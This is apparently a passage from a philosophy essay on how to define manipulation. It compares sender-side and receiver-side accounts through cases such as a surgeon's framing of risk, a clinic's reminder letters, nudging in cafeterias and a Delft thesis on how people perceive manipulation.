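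Renzo (2021), in *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm*, describes three versions of a case. In the first, Al gives Bianca overwhelming evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb that will kill many people. Al dislikes Clint and knows he has no such plan. In the second, odd lighting creates an optical illusion that misleads Bianca in the same way. In the third, Al reasonably but wrongly believes that Clint has a bomb, and he persuades Bianca in good faith. In all three, Bianca reasonably concludes that she has a duty to kill Clint.

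Bianca can't tell Al's lie from his honest error, and she reasons equally well in both cases. Renzo therefore accepts Sarah Buss's point that manipulation leaves people as able to act autonomously as other mistakes do. But he argues that the lie still affects who should bear the harm of stopping the attack. If someone has to use force to protect Clint, Al's liability to that force can reduce or replace Bianca's. If the lighting caused her mistake, nobody else can be liable in her place.

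Philosophers of free will face a similar problem. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr write that views that locate the trouble in the manipulator typically have difficulty with "natural force" cases, in which there is no manipulator.

The surgeon resembles the honest Al, except that what she said was true. She influenced her patient without manipulating him, but that doesn't make his decision any better. His agreement depended on her wording, which is as good a reason to go through the figures again as if she had chosen the wording to persuade him. Whether he also has a complaint against her depends on what she should have known. A surgeon who has read about framing effects and still gives only one figure out of habit is careless with her patients' decisions, and may wrong them without manipulating them.

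A receiver-side theorist could insist that she did manipulate him, because her words worked by introducing a mistake. But the optical illusion also introduced a mistake, and it would be odd to say the lighting manipulated Bianca. The theorist can exclude the lighting by requiring that a person do the influencing, but that requirement concerns the source of the influence, not what happened in Bianca's mind.

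### Joan's presents

Joan's extravagant presents make her neglectful relatives feel guilty, though she doesn't consciously intend this. The surgeon's case was accidental because she would have said the same thing even if the wording had had no effect on her patient. To apply that test to Joan, suppose her relatives were delighted with their presents, felt no guilt and went on neglecting her. If she would then lose interest in giving, the guilt was part of why she gave, whether or not she ever admitted this to herself. If she would carry on just as happily, the guilt is a side effect of her generosity.

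Manne tells the story so that the less flattering explanation is plausible. She also suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending *not* to. Theorists who require a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates anyone, but young children are a problem for their view. A three-year-old who has learned that crying brings a parent may have no plan at all, yet a theory on which children can't act manipulatively would be counterintuitive, according to the encyclopedia entry. The entry makes the same point about people whose personality disorders make manipulation habitual.

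On the less flattering explanation, Joan acts as she does because of the effect, as the clinic's staff do, except that she is unaware of it. Whether her relatives' reasoning goes wrong is a separate question. If they have neglected her, some guilt may be appropriate, and a receiver-side theorist could object only to any guilt beyond that.

### Influence that nobody can avoid

The surgeon can fairly say that she had to put the risk in some form. Defenders of nudges offer a similar excuse for people who choose an influence deliberately. Douglas, in *The Mere Substitution Defence of Nudging Works for Neurointerventions Too*, sets out the argument in steps. Applied to a cafeteria whose staff put healthy food at eye level, it runs:

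1. The arrangement influences customers only in ways of a kind that would have been present anyway, since some food has to be at eye level.
2. An arrangement doesn't wrong people if it adds no new kind of influence on their choices.
3. So the arrangement doesn't wrong the customers.

The example of the crowded subway car is a problem for the second step. Some bumping is inevitable there, so a parallel argument would excuse a man who bumps his rival out of the door, even though he plainly wrongs the rival.

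A nudge defender can reply that a shove aimed at the door differs in kind from a jostle. That seems right, but the cafeteria's arrangement also differs from the one it replaced. Douglas points out that the staff intend their influence, whereas a layout meant to save restocking time would influence customers only by accident. The deliberate layout will also usually steer people toward different food, since otherwise the staff would have had no reason to change it. Some critics think the intention matters morally. Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch, whom Douglas quotes, write that calculated shaping of choices "still imposes the will of one agent on another", even if chance would have influenced people just as strongly.

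If these differences matter morally, the defense covers hardly any nudges, but if they don't, Douglas argues, it covers too much. He imagines a cafeteria that sprays a safe drug into the air, giving customers a mild desire for the taste of vegetables. Brain chemistry always affects what people want to eat, so the spray also replaces one influence with another of the same general kind. But many people who accept the shelves would object to the spray.

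The philosopher Viktor Ivanković discusses the example and thinks nudges can be distinguished from drugs. His grounds include physical invasiveness, whether people know about the influence and can avoid it, and whether some such influence was inevitable. He concedes that each of these may be insufficient alone but argues that together they are enough. This is a reasonable defense of the cafeteria, but it no longer depends on inevitability alone.

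The surgeon can't avoid having some effect on her patient, but that would not excuse her for picking the survival figure because patients who hear it agree to more operations. The cafeteria staff did pick their layout for its effect, so they have to defend it by pointing to how easily customers can resist it. Someone who wants fries can walk past the salad and get them, while the rival in the subway can't get back on the train. The staff may therefore not be wronging anyone, but whether they are manipulating anyone depends on how manipulation is defined.

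### Definitions that look at both people

Several philosophers combine a condition on the sender with a condition on the receiver. On Renzo's 2025 account, someone manipulates another person only if they try to make that person respond badly to that person's own reasons. His 2021 paper adds that the manipulator has to use the other person's own powers of deliberation. So hitting someone on the head doesn't manipulate them, even though it prevents them from acting on their reasons. Tom Sawyer does manipulate his friends, because his pretended enthusiasm leads them to decide for themselves that they should paint the fence.

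Jason Hanna suggests that manipulation, or at least some of it, is the intentional use of nonrational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Like Renzo, he requires something of both people. Gorin requires only that the process of influence deliberately fail to track reasons. Cohen quotes the full definition Gorin builds on this idea, in which someone deliberately influences another person without coercion and at least one of these is true:

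- The sender thinks the receiver lacks sufficient reason to do what the sender wants.
- The sender thinks the receiver has sufficient reason, but that reason is not what motivates the sender.
- That reason does motivate the sender, who still deliberately gets the receiver to act on a different one.
- The sender exploits means that don't reliably track reasons, such as framing effects, powerful defaults or background music.

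Cohen's own view is that influence is manipulative to the degree that it resembles operating a mechanism, with no strict conditions. None of these philosophers discusses the clinic's letters, but their accounts can be applied to the four cases.

| The letter | Renzo | Hanna | Gorin | Cohen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff chose it for bookings, and it gives a good reason | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Depends on why the staff want bookings | Slightly manipulative |
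| Staff chose it for bookings, and it plays on patients' fears | Manipulation if the staff meant to distort patients' thinking | Manipulation if the staff knew it worked through fear | Manipulation | Strongly manipulative |
| Staff chose it for clarity, and it gives a good reason | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Not manipulation | Hardly manipulative at all |
| Staff chose it for clarity, and it happens to play on patients' fears | Not manipulation | Probably not manipulation | Not manipulation | Weakly manipulative |

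The accounts agree that the careful doctor whose phrasing accidentally frightens patients is not a manipulator, or is barely one. They disagree more about the letter that wins because it gives a good reason. On Gorin's definition, staff who want bookings to protect patients from illness would not manipulate them with the heart letter, because the patients' own reasons motivate the staff, but staff who want a bonus for each booking would manipulate them with the same letter.

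The simple sender-side and receiver-side views both count the frightening letter in the second row as manipulative. But if the staff never learn why it won, then on Renzo's account they haven't manipulated the patients, because they wanted bookings and didn't intend to disturb anyone's reasoning. The news site's headline software raises the same problem, because the editor wanted only to inform readers. Whether Hanna's wording covers the letter is less clear, because the staff use it intentionally but don't know that its force is nonrational. To count such cases as manipulation, a theorist has to drop the requirement that the sender intend the distortion and ask instead whether the distortion explains why the message was chosen.

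Hanna and Gorin also differ over helpful influence. Suppose a doctor uses framing to help a depressed patient reach the decision she would have reached when well. Hanna's definition doesn't count this as manipulation, because it requires that deliberation get worse. Gorin's does, because framing doesn't reliably track reasons even when it leads to a good decision. Cohen objects that Gorin's definition also seems to include a friendly pat on the shoulder that encourages a colleague. It would presumably include the cafeteria too, since the staff rely on where a dish sits and not on any reason to eat it.

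Cohen thinks that requiring both a faulty process and a bad result in the target's mind would exclude too many cases. In one example, Michael gives Rachel excellent career advice, which he means to follow himself. He knows she compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he hides his enthusiasm by speaking in a flat voice. Cohen thinks Michael acts manipulatively, although his reasons and motive are good and the flat voice protects Rachel from an irrational reaction. Renzo and Hanna would presumably have to disagree, but that doesn't seem a serious problem for them, since plenty of people would call Michael tactful.

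### Whether a definition can do the sorting

Another of Cohen's examples is more damaging to the search for a definition. David tells Dina, truthfully, that a party would be excellent for her career, but he is really hoping that her friend will come along. Cohen thinks David manipulated Dina if he sought her out knowing that she was attracted to him, but not if she had asked him whether to go. None of Gorin's four conditions concerns who started the conversation. Cohen concludes that people need a practical grasp of manipulation before they can apply the definition correctly.

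A receiver-side theorist can explain part of the difference without appealing to a prior grasp of the word. When David seeks Dina out, she is likely to think he wants to see her there, and he lets her think so. When she asks him first, she has less reason to read anything into his reply. The difference would then be that in the first case she has a false belief about the speaker, as Green's voters do.

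Cohen can accept this explanation of one case and still doubt that any single condition will cover every case. His alternative, a list of features, faces its own objections. Cardiff University's *Unravelling the Complexity of Manipulation Theories* (2024) argues that such lists can leave designers with conflicting requirements, for example when being transparent gets in the way of preventing harm. It also objects that a list doesn't explain what manipulative acts have in common. Cohen can answer the second objection, since the comparison with operating a mechanism connects his features. But this doesn't resolve the first, because a hospital that learns its letter is somewhat manipulative still has to decide whether to send it.

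Klenk instead uses two words, "manipulative" for what the sender does and "manipulated" for the resulting behavior or state of mind. This seems to resolve both disputes about the clinic's letters. Staff who mail a good argument for its effect would act manipulatively without manipulating anyone, and the surgeon's patient would be manipulated even though nobody acted manipulatively.

Klenk's own account doesn't give those results. He thinks behavior is manipulated only if an injustice explains it. If Othello had come to suspect Desdemona because of a bad dream, his suspicion would be tragic but not manipulated. Much the same is true of the surgeon's patient if the surgeon took reasonable care. But if her carelessness deprived him of a balanced explanation he was entitled to, an injustice helps explain his agreement, and by Klenk's standard he may have been manipulated even though she had no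 wish to influence him.

The heart letter also turns out differently. Klenk says that a sender's disregard for reasons can itself be the injustice, as Iago's was. If the staff owed their patients more concern for reasons than they showed, a patient who thought carefully and booked for a good reason might still count as manipulated, because the staff's attitude helps explain why that letter reached her. This is consistent with Klenk's view that true beliefs can be manipulated. But it makes an account meant to describe what happens to the receiver depend on the sender's duties, so the two words no longer separate the sender's side from the receiver's. They would do so only if "manipulated" meant that the person's reasoning went wrong, and then Othello would count as manipulated by his bad dream.

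Anne Barnhill and Sophie Gibert doubt that ethicists need to settle such questions. Barnhill suggests that, for many purposes in applied ethics, it is more useful to identify what makes people call an influence manipulative and ask whether that kind of influence is objectionable. In the surgeon's case, it is that a one-sided figure decided the matter. The remedy is to give both figures and check that the patient understands them, whether or not anyone calls the original wording manipulative. In Joan's case, it is the guilt, and her relatives might do best to talk to her about it.

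Gibert traces the wrong of manipulation to the infringement of some other right. Cohen, in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, reaches the compatible conclusion that manipulation isn't even *pro tanto* wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. If either is right, showing that the clinic manipulated its patients would not yet show that it wronged them. According to the encyclopedia entry, Gibert must find a right behind every clear case of wrongful manipulation, and people must have independent grounds to believe in that right. A patient's right to fair information from a doctor easily passes that test, but a right not to receive manipulative presents from an aunt would look invented for the purpose.

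Doing without a definition works best for people who can examine one case at a time, but lawmakers who ban manipulation have to tell companies in advance what they may not do. Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept precisely, but he thinks an approximate definition is enough for a legal right if it covers the kinds of manipulation that governments should regulate. A law with this modest aim could exclude both the surgeon and Joan.

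### What people call manipulation

Many of these arguments appeal to what it seems natural to say, so it would help to know what people's judgments depend on. Dekker (2024) tested this on a small scale in *Steps towards understanding perceived manipulation in environmental government communication*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Dekker wrote a fictitious campaign that used social norms, such as what other people do, to influence energy use in the Netherlands. The campaign came from either the government or an energy supplier, and it either gave reasons for its goal or didn't. The 100 Dutch respondents rated how manipulative it was, and how far it bypassed rationality, hid its influence, used trickery and showed indifference to their reasons.

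Participants who thought the campaign bypassed rationality or was indifferent to reasons also tended to find it manipulative. Whether they saw it as covert or as trickery did not significantly predict that judgment, though they often mentioned both when they described manipulation in their own words. It made no difference whether the government or the energy supplier ran the campaign.

This does not clearly show that ordinary judgments follow both views. Bypassing is a fact about the receiver and indifference a fact about the sender, but the evidence for indifference is weaker than it looks. Leaving out the reasons made the campaign seem more indifferent and more covert, but not more manipulative. The link between indifference and manipulation comes only from comparing different respondents' ratings, and a respondent who disliked the campaign might have rated it worse on both.

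Dekker also acknowledges that the respondents were a highly educated convenience sample and that only two questions measured bypassing. Klenk, whose indifference view supplied one of the four ideas tested, was one of the thesis's two supervisors. The weak result for covertness fits his argument that manipulators needn't hide what they are doing. Cardiff University cites a 2021 study of web users by Bongard-Blanchy and colleagues to support the same point, and its title begins "I am Definitely Manipulated, Even When I am Aware of it".

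The thesis measured how a campaign seemed to people. It didn't test whether the campaign bypassed anyone's reasoning, or whether people would have judged it differently if it had done so by accident. A questionnaire about the surgeon could vary her intent and the effect on the patient separately. Some respondents would read that she chose the survival figure because it gets more patients to agree, and others that she took it from the trial without a thought. Half of each group would read that the patient agreed because of the wording, and the other half that he worked out the death rate for himself and agreed anyway. All respondents would then say whether she acted manipulatively and, separately, whether the patient was manipulated.
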